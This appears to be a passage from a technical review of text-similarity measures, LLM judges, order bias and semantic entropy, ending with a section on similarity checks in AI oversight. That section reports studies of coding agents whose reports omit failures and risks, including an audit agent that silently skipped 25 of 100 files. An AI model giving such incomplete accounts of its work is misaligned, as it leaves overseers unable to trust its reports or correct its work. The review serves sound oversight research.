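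The models' gains were also limited. Embeddings of sentences with reversed spatial relations or negations moved clearly further from the originals, but the scores for sentences with swapped roles still overlapped with those for other kinds of pairs. Ralev and colleagues explain the trade-off with a geometric argument. If a sentence's embedding has to stay close to those of its main words, it approaches their sum, which is the same whatever order the words come in. This would make "the dog bit the man" hard to separate from "the man bit the dog".

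The training may partly explain the size of the loss. It took only about four minutes per model, and in the extra examples the correct match for a sentence was the sentence itself, not a paraphrase, so the models could learn to separate a sentence from near-copies without learning to recognise faithful rewordings. By contrast, when Myntti and colleagues trained models with paraphrases, accuracy on the original task hardly fell.

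A second program can avoid the trade-off by checking only the candidates that an ordinary embedding search has found. Ralev and colleagues tested several such programs, all using the cosines between every word of one text and every word of the other. One of them, MaxSim, calculates the same thing as BERTScore's recall, with the query as the reference. It improved search results but gave near-copies with changed meanings almost the highest possible score. A small neural network trained on the whole table of cosines was much better at separating out these near-copies. Word-by-word comparison is therefore not enough by itself, because nearly every word in a reversed sentence still has an excellent match.

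### Which errors come from which cause

The symmetry of a similarity score doesn't explain why it can be high when one text reverses the other's meaning, because the two texts contradict each other whichever comes first. A directional score may differ between the two orders, but both values could still be high.

MaxSim accepts reversals even though it is directional. BERTScore's recall is also directional, but its margin on the edited statutes was 0.023, compared with 0.022 for the symmetric F1. The highest margin, 0.670, came from taking the lower of the two entailment probabilities, a symmetric score because swapping the texts doesn't change it. Each one-way probability did worse, probably because some edits preserve entailment in one direction. For example, if a driver must stop, the driver may stop, and what holds for all vehicles holds for some. Checking both directions can catch changes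 that a one-way check misses.

The simplest way to make cosine directional is to divide the dot product by only one embedding's length. This wouldn't fix Lin's example either, because all three embeddings have the same length, so the reversal would still rank first.

| Error | Would a directional score help? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts "keep" for "stop" | no | too little weight on the decisive word |
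| Accepts a sentence with swapped roles | no | too little weight on who does what |
| Rejects a faithful rewording | no | too much weight on shared wording |
| Accepts "may" for "must" | only in one of the two orders | too little weight on the strength of a duty |
| Treats an omission like an addition when only one is acceptable | yes | symmetry |
| Can't tell whether a missing detail matters | no | no information about the purpose |

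The first four errors are closer to the problem of context than to the problem of direction. How much a difference should count depends on the reason for the comparison. Someone searching for advice about tablets and rashes would want both the original leaflet sentence and its reversal, so a search engine can reasonably give little weight to the difference between "stop" and "keep". An editor checking the same sentences has to give that difference nearly all the weight. This explanation relies only on the well-supported point that people weigh features according to the question they have to answer, not on Tversky's disputed claim that the other items in a set change the weights.

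Entailment models complicate this explanation. They aren't told the purpose of a comparison either, and they treat a leaflet and a film review alike, yet they responded far more strongly to the edited statutes than the embedding scores did. They also beat BERTScore in Chen and Eger's test, which included faithful paraphrases, unlike Baral's. A check on meaning can therefore work fairly well with one fixed purpose, as long as it was trained for that purpose and not for finding related texts.

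Entailment models also read both texts together, so their advantage could come from that as well as from their training. The search experiments suggest that both matter. Training on the distinction only partly improved single embeddings, and comparing words without that training failed. The network that compared words and was trained on the distinction did best.

This advantage doesn't carry over reliably to new texts. On the separately written instructions in Frias's audit, the entailment model's AUROC was 0.533, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.36 to 0.71) because that set had only ten faithful rewrites. The model may be moderately useful there or no use at all, but even the top of the interval is below the 0.831 it reached on the first set.

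## Language models as judges of similarity

A language model acting as a judge processes both texts in a single prompt instead of first reducing each to one embedding. It can therefore compare "stop" in the reference directly with "keep" in the candidate, and the prompt can state the purpose of the comparison. This means an LLM judge could account for direction and context in ways that ordinary cosine similarity can't. Whether it does depends on the prompt's wording and how consistently the model follows it.

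### Where direction and context enter

A judge's prompt usually contains the two texts, the criteria, and the form of the answer, such as "yes" or a number from 0 to 100. The criteria can supply context. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), models and people choose which of two items is more like a third, and the instructions specify whether to judge by size or by kind.

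The judge can also be given context in the form of a question that both texts answer. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) groups answers with the prompt "Do Answer 1 and Answer 2 give the same answer to the question?" The full leaflet sentence and the version without the condition should count as the same answer to "I have a rash, so should I keep taking the tablets?" but not to "When should I stop taking the tablets?"

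Whether a judge is directional depends more on its grading rule than on how the prompt labels the texts. In the *CorpusQA* (2026) prompt, the texts are labelled "Answer 1" and "Answer 2", and neither is the standard. The *FactCorrector* (2026) prompt has a reference and a candidate, but under its rule a candidate fails if it adds or removes critical information. In one of its examples, the reference mentions a red car and the candidate only a car, so the right verdict is "no". The verdict should also be "no" if the two sentences were swapped. A judge is directional only if its rule treats omissions and additions differently, as the SimpleQA grader's rule does.

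A prompt also has to present one text before the other. This order is separate from which text is the reference and which is the candidate, and it often affects the verdict even though it shouldn't.

### The country experiment with language models

The study in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* repeated Tversky and Gati's country ratings in 2024 with eight models: Mistral 7B, three sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model rated 21 pairs of countries from 0 to 20 in both orders. The researchers used three wordings:

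- "assess the degree to which" one country "is similar to" the other
- "is" one country "similar to" the other
- "how similar are" the two countries

They also used four temperatures, from 0.001 to 1.5, which made 8 × 3 × 4 = 96 settings. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is.

A setting counted as human-like if ratings were significantly higher when the less prominent country came first, and if ratings for the two orders did not differ significantly when a single prompt asked for both. According to the text, nine settings met both criteria, but the results table lists only eight.

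That is weak evidence of asymmetry. The researchers used a one-sided test at the 5% level, so about five of the 96 settings would pass the first criterion by chance even if order made no difference. The smallest p-value in the table is 0.017, which would not be significant after correcting for so many tests. One of GPT-4's 12 settings appears in the table.

Three of the eight listed settings asked "how similar are" the two countries, a wording in which neither country is the subject. Tversky's focusing hypothesis predicts no asymmetry for that wording. If the asymmetries in those three settings aren't due to chance, the countries' positions in the prompt are a more likely explanation.

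The second criterion is also questionable. The researchers assumed that people who see both orders would give the same rating twice, but human ratings were most asymmetric when each person rated both orders. Symmetric ratings in that condition therefore make a model less like those people.

All eight models are several generations old. Newer studies have mostly covered other questions, such as how a judge's similarity score responds to a known change in meaning.

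### One altered sentence in a longer document

Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, gave seven models pairs of documents drawn from Wikipedia that were identical except for one sentence. A program altered that sentence by inserting "not", by swapping "and" with "or", or by replacing a name, place or date with another from the same article. Zero to nine sentences came before the altered one and zero to nine after it, which gives 100 positions. The surrounding sentences came either from the original article or from an unrelated one. Combining the 100 positions with the seven models, three kinds of change and two kinds of surrounding text gives 4,200 settings, each with at least 100 pairs of documents.

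The seven models scored similarity from 0 to 100, with instructions to judge meaning instead of wording. All of them lowered the score most for negation, less for a replaced name and least for a swap of "and" and "or", but these differences varied greatly in size. The table shows results for three of the models. In its last two rows, the sentences were surrounded by their original text.

| | GPT-4o | Gemma 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
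|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for a single sentence and its negation | 18 | 18 | 52 |
| Gap between swapping "and" with "or" and negating | 37 points | 15 points | 5 to 6 points |
| Extra penalty for a change early in the document | up to 5.3 points | up to 6.0 points | at most about 1 point |

Position had little effect on the other four models too. GPT-4o's preference reversed for two of the three kinds of change when the surrounding text was unrelated, so such a preference isn't a fixed trait of a model.

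Unrelated surrounding text raised the score in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and change, by up to 9.7 points. This could be because an altered sentence contradicts related text but not unrelated text. For example, a sentence denying that an airport is busy conflicts with an article that describes the airport as a major hub, but not with an article about a film. The original and altered sentences were the same whether the surrounding text was related or not, so the judges weren't scoring only the change between them.

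These scores also make thresholds unreliable. When one sentence was negated in documents of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or higher, compared with 16% for GPT-4o. A hospital that used Sol to check whole leaflets with a threshold of 90 would probably pass nearly every leaflet with one reversed instruction. Checking one sentence at a time would work better, since Sol's average score for a single sentence and its negation was 52.

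Scores depended heavily on the criteria in the prompt, as they should if a judge can take account of purpose. The main prompt described four bands of scores and gave credit for a shared topic. When Aksoy and colleagues replaced these bands with the STS Benchmark scale, which is based on equivalence, Gemma's average score for documents with a negated sentence fell from 81 to 64. When the prompt had no bands, the average was 91.

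Even on the stricter scale, Gemma placed 75% of the documents with a swapped "and" or "or" in the top band, which the prompt reserved for complete equivalence. In a leaflet, such a swap could turn "a rash or a fever" into "a rash and a fever", so that patients with only one symptom would keep taking the drug.

The researchers also tried calculating the score with a formula instead of asking the judge for it. Gemma listed the relations stated in each document, such as who did what, and a program computed the share of relations the two lists had in common. Identical documents averaged only 58 out of 100, because Gemma often phrased the same relation differently the second time. A pair with an altered sentence outscored an identical pair of the same length about 40% of the time. With the three prompts that asked for a score directly, identical documents scored 100 in over 99% of cases.

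The experiment measures the judges' sensitivity to changes but doesn't test their accuracy. It has no human ratings to show whether a document with one negated sentence deserves a score of 81 or 64. It also has no faithful rewordings, so a judge could do well by lowering its score whenever a document contains an extra "not". The position effects concern where a change occurs within a document. Aksoy and colleagues report no test that swaps the two documents, so the results don't show whether their order affects the score.

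Judges can also miss a change in how strongly a text states a claim. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measures how much seven judges' grades respond to edited claims. The response was 0.383 for edits that made a claim cover more cases and 0.262 for edits that made it stronger. It was weakest, at 0.210, for edits that removed a hedge, such as changing "the tablets may cause a rash" to "the tablets cause a rash". The edits that removed a hedge were shorter on average, which may explain part of the difference.

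### How much order still matters

The best evidence on presentation order comes from preference judgments, in which a judge chooses the better of two answers. Two answers can be equally good without having the same meaning, so these results don't directly measure errors in judging whether texts mean the same thing, but they show how much a judge's verdict can depend on which text comes first.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the answers in 439 comparisons. A judge may also change its verdict when it gets exactly the same prompt twice, so they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition:

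$$\text{order effect}=\text{share changed by the swap}-\text{share changed by repetition}$$

The correction matters for some models, such as Qwen3.8-27B, which changed about 9% of its verdicts when the comparison was repeated unchanged. After the correction, swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for each of five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024.

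The same study found larger order effects in typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight showed a position bias despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore the order, and one changed 24% of its verdicts.

Order effects also persist in ordinary LLM judges. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas on significance and clarity, and its verdicts were consistent in both orders only 72% to 76% of the time. Some of the inconsistency might have appeared even if the comparisons had been repeated in the same order. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever text came second in 794 comparisons and whichever came first in only one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half for each of 21 judges. The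 distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the much smaller Qwen3 8B.

Differences between the tasks probably explain some of this variation. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared six answers to each of 650 questions. Inconsistency was about three times as high when all six came from the same model and were close in quality as when they came from models of very different ability. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. People's verdicts on complex tasks were also inconsistent for 33% of pairs.

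The order of the options can also determine whether a judge notices a real error. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original research design and a version with a planted flaw, and often picked the original in only one of the two orders. When Claude Opus 4.6 picked the original in one order and the flawed version in the other, 92% of its explanations for the correct choice identified the flaw.

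The effect was much smaller in one task closer to a judgment of meaning. *Is It JUST Semantics?* (2025) tests whether sentence order affects how models compare the use of the word "just" in two sentences. The average difference between the two orders was statistically significant but never exceeded 0.039, which the researchers considered minimal. Larger differences in individual pairs could still cancel out in such an average.

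### Cycles in LLM judgments

A judge can also be inconsistent across three texts. If it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, its choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the three fits them all.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, counted such cycles in judgments of 30 documents with eight summaries each. Their four judges were older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. For coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of the possible triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. But across all four criteria, 33% to 67% of the documents had at least one cycle.

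Much of the difference between these figures arises because each document has many triples. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so if each had an independent 0.8% chance of being a cycle, 1 − 0.992⁵⁶ = 36% of documents would have at least one. Llama, the judge with that rate, had cycles in 33% of documents. Mistral Small's cycles were more concentrated. Its rate of 4.1% would put a cycle in about 90% of documents if they were spread evenly, but only 50% had one, and in the worst document 17 of the 56 triples were cycles. Ranking methods designed to resolve cycles didn't consistently improve agreement with people.

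*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that cycles are more common for GPT-4 Turbo when the options are close in quality. A judge might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for brevity, so a cycle doesn't prove that any single verdict is wrong. People also weigh features differently from one comparison to the next. Feng and colleagues suspected that judges shift their criteria in this way. When judges first wrote down their own criteria for a question, the inconsistency between orders fell by 16%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking fell by 11%.

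A judge can also be inconsistent about equivalence, accepting A as equivalent to B and B as equivalent to C but rejecting A as equivalent to C. At least one of these verdicts must be wrong, because equivalence is transitive. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines a similar inconsistency for preferences, in which a judge rates A and B as tied, and B and C as tied, but prefers one of A and C to the other. This needn't be an error if a tie only means that the difference is too small to matter, since two small differences can add up to one that matters.

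Direct evidence on equivalence is scarcer. *Functional Entropy* (2026) uses an LLM to group pieces of code that it judges to do the same thing, and compares the groups with the results of running the code. More than 93% of the groups were consistent with those results, so the LLM rarely grouped code that behaves differently. The figure doesn't show how often the LLM separated code that behaves the same.

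Some rules that seem to test for equivalence aren't transitive, even when the judge applies them correctly. The date rule in *Anchor and Check* (2026) treats a missing month or day as compatible with any value, so "2000" is compatible with both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, although those two dates aren't compatible with each other. If a program groups answers with such a rule, the groups can depend on which answer it reads first. When it makes decisions, the method in *Anchor and Check* avoids this problem by comparing every answer with one fixed answer. A check against a single approved leaflet could do the same.

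### When order dependence is an error

If a model rates North Korea's similarity to China as 13 out of 20 with the countries in one order and 14 in the other, it isn't necessarily mistaken, because nobody can say which rating is correct. But equivalence is symmetric, so if a judge calls two texts equivalent in only one order, one of its two judgments must be wrong.

Developers can find errors without human labels by having the judge assess each pair in both orders. If 6% of pairs get different verdicts in the two orders, at least 3% of all verdicts are wrong. The true share could be much higher, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict in both orders, as one that accepts every pair would do whenever the meanings differ.

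Asking for a verdict in both orders and averaging the results removes a constant preference for one position. When Lukassen and colleagues did this with the typed decision models, it doubled the number of calls and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. Cancelling a position bias therefore doesn't make a judge much more accurate by itself. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) describes a possible way to avoid some of the extra calls, by predicting from a model's internal activations in one order whether the swap would change its verdict.

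Averaging can do harm when the task is directional. Let *D*(*r*,*c*) be the score that candidate *c* should get against reference *r*. Suppose that a judge adds *b* points when the candidate comes last in the prompt and subtracts *b* when it comes first. If the developer changes only the positions and keeps the labels "reference" and "candidate" on the same texts, the average is

$$\tfrac12\big[(D(r,c)+b)+(D(r,c)-b)\big]=D(r,c)$$

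Suppose the hospital allows sound extra advice. The version that adds "and call your doctor" should get 90 out of 100. If the longer sentence were the reference, the original should get only 40, because the advice to call the doctor would be missing. With *b* = 5, the two ways of swapping give these results:

| What the developer swaps | First score | Second score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The positions, with the labels kept on the same texts | 95 | 85 | 90 |
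| The texts' roles, with the candidate always last | 95 | 45 | 70 |

Swapping the roles and averaging the two scores gives the useful addition and the harmful omission the same result, 70. It also doesn't remove the position bias, because the candidate comes last both times. If the prompt has no labels, swapping the texts' positions also swaps their roles, so averaging always makes the score symmetric.

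Averages of yes-or-no verdicts are ambiguous too. If the judge is asked whether the second text contains everything in the first, the right answers for the leaflet sentence and the version with the extra advice are "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, which average 0.5. A judge asked about equivalence would also average 0.5 if it mistakenly rejected a faithful rewording in one order. The developer has to keep both verdicts to tell a real difference in content from a mistake.

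A stricter rule for equivalence accepts a candidate only if the judge outputs "yes" in both orders. If a judge wrongly accepted 10% of bad candidates and wrongly rejected 10% of good ones in each order, and the errors were independent, the rule would lower wrong acceptances to 1% but raise wrong rejections to 19%. That could suit drug instructions, where an editor can review the rejected sentences. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because a judge that fails to detect a change from "may" to "will" in one order is likely to miss it in the other.

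## Similarity checks in the oversight of AI systems

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it writes and does. Models produce far more text than anyone can read, so similarity scores are an attractive way to automate the checking. The table lists four uses of these scores, with the relation each use requires, the relation that a check often measures instead, and the most serious error.

| Use | Relation needed | Relation often measured | Costly error |
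|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting made-up answers | same answer to the question | two-way entailment, or a cosine above a threshold | grouping different answers together, which hides the model's guessing |
| Comparing reasoning traces | same supporting steps | cosine between the whole texts | treating two different justifications as one |
| Summarising an agent's work for a reviewer | the summary can replace the full record for the reviewer's questions | whether the summary mentions an event or resembles the record | leaving out a failure or a risk |
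| Checking a rewritten instruction | same duties and limits | cosine above a threshold | accepting a reversed or weakened instruction |

A similarity score's symmetry is most likely to cause errors when the score compares a summary with a record, because only that relation has a direction.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it into a test for confabulations, the paper's term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model may correctly name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C on one run and wrongly name it as KRAS G12D on the next.

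The method has four steps:

1. The program samples several answers to the question, usually about ten, with some randomness in the model's choice of words.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers match if each entails the other, given the question. The program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
3. It estimates the probability *p*(*c*) of each group *c*, either from the model's own probabilities or by counting answers, and computes the entropy.
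4. If the entropy is above a chosen threshold, it flags the answer as a likely confabulation.

The entropy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_{c}p(c)\ln p(c)$$

It is zero if all the answers have the same meaning, and rises as they spread over more groups.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the ten answers are "Paris" five times, "Paris, France" three times and "Lyon" twice. If the answers are compared without the question, "Paris" doesn't entail "Paris, France", because it could mean Paris, Texas. The three answers form three groups, and the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. If they are compared with the question, the first two answers mean the same thing and merge into a group of eight. The entropy falls to −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50 nats. A program with a threshold of 0.8 nats would raise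 an alarm in the first case but not in the second.

A comparison that also merged "Lyon" with "Paris" would give an entropy of zero. Wrong splits cause false alarms, but wrong merges are usually worse for oversight because they hide real disagreement and nobody looks at an answer that passes. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that audits of LLM judges on short factual questions found that about 94% of the grouping was accurate, and most of the errors were splits between long-winded refusals to answer.

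The original results were good for their time. Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a model with 30 billion parameters, on trivia questions. Its ten answers to each question had 3.9 different meanings on average when its main answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. A wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one with probability 0.83 (the AUROC). The entailment model's labels matched the researchers' own for about 93% of the trivia samples, but for only 61% of samples from another dataset when the researchers increased the randomness until many answers were nonsense.

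Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and tasks, with models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer. Much stronger models have since replaced all of those in the test.

### When two answers count as the same

Later critics have focused on how these methods group answers. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that the comparison between answers limits the methods more than the formula that combines the results. They took correct answers and changed only the key fact, for example from "The capital is Paris" to "The capital is Madrid". The average cosine similarity between the original and altered answers was still 0.91.

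Entailment models made the opposite error. They gave pairs of correct answers an average score of 0.29 when one answer was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. The average was 0.27 when one answer was a full sentence and the other a bare name. Hoche and colleagues chose these pairs for their difference in length or form, so the low scores don't contradict the 93% agreement on ordinary samples.

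Their alternative is an embedding model that takes the question together with each answer as input. They trained it on sets of three answers to the same question, two correct and one incorrect, so that the correct answers' embeddings would be close together and the incorrect one's farther away. Using this model for the comparisons improved existing methods in 120 of 126 tests. The best version had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

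The new score is still a symmetric cosine between two embeddings. Its advantage comes from the question, the training examples or both. The wrong answers in training are close in wording and topic to the right ones, much like the paraphrases that improved instruction-following in search.

Ordinary embeddings may be good enough for some of this work. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026) replace entailment with a clustering method that looks for compact, well-separated groups of embeddings, and they report only a limited loss of performance. Such a method could separate "Paris" from "Madrid" at a cosine similarity of 0.91 if the paraphrases of each answer were even closer to one another. A fixed threshold is less flexible. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.75, which would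 merge "Paris" with "Madrid" if its embedding model also scored them near 0.91.

The right grouping also depends on how much detail matters. The medical study *Calibrated?* (2026) prompts a model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, but to separate answers that recommend different drugs. These instructions conflict if five answers recommend ibuprofen and five recommend naproxen, which belong to the same class. The first instruction puts all ten answers in one group, with an entropy of 0, while the second makes two groups, with an entropy of 0.69. The right choice depends on whether the patient could safely take either drug.

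### Groups that depend on order

Even with a clear standard, a judge's verdicts on pairs may not be transitive, in which case no grouping fits every verdict. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged that their groups could therefore depend on the order of the answers, though they noticed no problem when they inspected the results.

Loosening the rule to avoid wrong splits can make this worse. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model asked about the launch of a television service answered "1998" on some runs and "1 October 1998" on others. Strict two-way entailment put these answers in separate groups, which raised a false alarm. For a later experiment on biographies, the researchers used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other.

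Like the date rule in *Anchor and Check*, this rule would merge the year with the full date but isn't transitive, so the same answers could pass or fail depending on their order. For example, a third answer might be "3 May 1998". If "1998" comes first, both dates match it and all three answers form one group, with an entropy of 0. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" joins it but "3 May 1998" doesn't, and the entropy is 0.64.

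In *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, Liu (2025) instead treats the verdicts as noisy evidence. Liu links two texts in a network when the judge calls them equivalent. Spectral clustering, a standard method, then looks for densely linked groups, so a few wrong verdicts needn't change the result. Liu proves that the error in the entropy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of texts, if the groups are of similar size. The proof assumes that the judge is equally likely to confuse any two different meanings.

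Real judges probably confuse close meanings more often than distant ones. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, studied this case for three possible meanings. In their model, the judge calls answers with meanings *a* and *b* equivalent with probability

$$q+\Delta M_{ab}$$

where *q* is a constant, the table *M* gives the pattern for each pair of meanings, and Δ determines how much the verdicts reveal. If Δ is close to zero, the judge is almost equally likely to accept any pair.

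To find the limits of such a judge, the researchers let Δ shrink as *n*^(−β) while the number of answers *n* grows. If the judge has one error rate for all pairs of different meanings and one rate of correct matches, the entropy estimate can still converge on the true value when β is below 3/4. If the errors depend on the pair, the limit falls to 2/3 for some judges and 5/8 for others. Beyond the limit, no estimation method works, however many answers the program collects, even if it knows every error rate exactly. These results apply to judges whose verdicts carry very little information, so they don't predict the size of the error with ten answers and a good judge.

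### Errors that every sample repeats

Comparing answers more accurately doesn't help when they all agree on a falsehood. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address models that are consistently wrong, for example because their training data contained errors or because training led them to mislead users.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model makes consistently. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.82 and 0.92 on other errors. The poor result follows almost directly from the definition, since answers with identical meanings have zero semantic entropy. The definition doesn't explain why larger models made far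 fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

If this trend continues, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which one Qwen model made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers on a second model's internal activations as it read the first model's answer. Combining these with classifiers based on the first model improved detection of self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.93.

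### Comparing reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the visible text in which a model works towards its answer. Reviewers can read it for signs of a mistake or unwanted behaviour, although it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Two models, or one model in two languages, can reach the same answer with different traces, so matching answers don't show that reviewers have the same evidence for them.

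Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, compared traces from six models in seven languages, keeping only pairs in which both answers were correct. They measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of the whole responses. They also measured structural similarity by matching each sentence, and then each step, with its closest counterpart in the other trace and combining the scores from the two directions into an F1, much as BERTScore does with tokens. A separate measure checked whether the matched steps came in the same order.

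In each set of traces, between 52% and 67% of the pairs in the top quarter by cosine similarity were not in the top quarter by structural similarity. If the two rankings were unrelated, the figure would be 75%. Cosine similarity therefore partly reflects the steps, but it is a poor substitute for comparing the steps directly.

Bilingual annotators then rated whether the reasoning was equivalent in 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs, all by Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the rank correlation between their ratings and each measure.

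| Measure | English–Chinese | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Order of the steps | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Cosine of the whole responses | −0.07 | 0.03 |

The cosine was unrelated to the differences people noticed, which were mostly missing content and changes in the level of detail or the order of steps. An LLM judge given the same instructions followed the human ratings less closely than structural similarity did, and never assigned the label "substantially different". The samples are small and the annotators agreed only moderately. All three measures are symmetric, so symmetry can't explain the cosine's failure. A single embedding of a long text may record its topic and conclusion better than its individual steps.

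A problem can have several correct solutions, so traces can differ without either being wrong. Sun and colleagues looked at 11,401 pairs of traces with matching answers, of which 225 shared a wrong answer. The quarter of pairs with the lowest structural similarity contained 44% of these errors, compared with 29% for the quarter with the lowest cosine similarity. A reviewer would have to read about 2,850 pairs in the first of these quarters to find 99 errors, or about 29 pairs per error. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared questions of equal difficulty. They don't claim to show that differences between traces harm verification or safety, which would require a study of people using the traces.

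### Summaries of agent activity

An AI agent that writes software may read files, run commands and change code for hours before a person looks at the result. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) describes the usual review, in which the reviewer sees only the changes to the code and the agent's description of them. The main danger is that the description leaves out a failure, because the reviewer is then unlikely to investigate it.

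*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured omission in 5,115 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The agents' final reports referred to about one action in eleven. This figure overstates the problem, because most actions are routine and the method matched each claim with at most one action. For example, a report that "all the tests pass" would be matched with only one test run even if the agent had run ten. The share of omitted actions was about the same whether or not a person later had to correct the work.

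The same study shows how a symmetric score can give the wrong result. The researchers wanted to know whether reports resemble what an agent did or what it had planned to do. A report is much shorter than a log of actions, so they used a directional score, the share of the report's steps that also occur in the other text in the same order. Suppose a report lists five steps, and all five appear in the same order in a log of 60 actions, but only four do in a plan of six steps. The directional score is 100% for the log and 80% for the plan, whereas a symmetric score that also counts the unmatched steps in the other text would be higher for the plan.

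| Score | Report and log | Report and plan |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the report's steps found in the other text | 5/5 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| F1 | 10/65 = 0.15 | 8/11 = 0.73 |

The directional score correctly ranks the log first, while F1 ranks the plan first only because the plan is short. Using the directional score, the researchers found that the further the agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan relative to its actions. Reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the actions.

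A check in this direction detects steps that the agent made up, but it can't detect omissions. In the example, the report gets full marks although it leaves out 55 of the 60 actions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which the agent never opened 25 of 100 files. Its report listed what it had covered and didn't claim that it had read every file, but it never mentioned the 25. The agent also missed two of four planted defects, though both were in files it had read in full.

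Measuring the share of actions that a report mentions would expose such gaps, but it would also penalise a report for leaving out trivial steps. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether a report can replace the record. They wrote 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, including failures, risks and decisions, and had a language model answer them from different texts.

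| What the reader could see | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly, so they had information that their reports didn't convey. The gap was still 35 points at the end of 30 tasks in which the agent had fixed the problem, and 36 points for questions that two language models both rated as relevant to a supervisor. One agent had noticed that changing a password could cause a server error on a user's other device, but its reports didn't explain when this would happen.

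A check that only looks for mentions would miss much of this gap. Human annotators found that, for more than half of the missing information by weight, the reports mentioned the matter but gave too little detail to answer the question. Adding a bare mention to such reports had no measurable effect, while adding evidence raised the score 19 points more than a bare mention did. A report that refers to "a fake database test" may look similar to the record, but a reader can't tell from it which scripts the agent wrote or what they tested.

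The readers in this experiment were language models, so the experiment measures what the reports contain, not how well human supervisors would do. Studies show that people often miss errors even with more information. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised coding agents whose work contained defects that an ordinary test run might not reveal. The participants resolved 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of the agent's steps and assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't make their final judgments meaningfully more accurate. Neither study shows that omissions from summaries caused the missed errors.

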